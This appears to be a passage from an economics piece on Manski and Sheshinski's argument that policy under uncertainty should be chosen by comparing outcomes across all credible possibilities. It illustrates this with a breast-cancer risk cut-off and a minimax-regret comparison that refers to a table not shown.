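Even direct evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs doesn't show how much harm the mistakes do. In one of Manski and Sheshinski's examples, an American guideline recommends more aggressive care for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.7%, and routine checks for those below it. Suppose this cut-off is right for a doctor's patients. A doctor who thinks a patient's risk is 10% when it is really 3% still chooses the right care, while one who thinks it is 1.5% when it is really 1.9% makes a much smaller error but chooses the wrong care. That choice probably does the patient little harm, because the two kinds of care are about equally good near the cut-off.

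Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should stop using convenient assumptions about people's preferences and mistakes to claim that they have found the best policy. They recommend comparing policies across all the possibilities that credible evidence leaves open, for example by choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the four rows in the table were the only possibilities, this rule would favour free choice. The share of people getting their preferred option under free choice could be as much as 60 percentage points below the share under the best policy, compared with 100 points if everyone had to take a or everyone had to take c.
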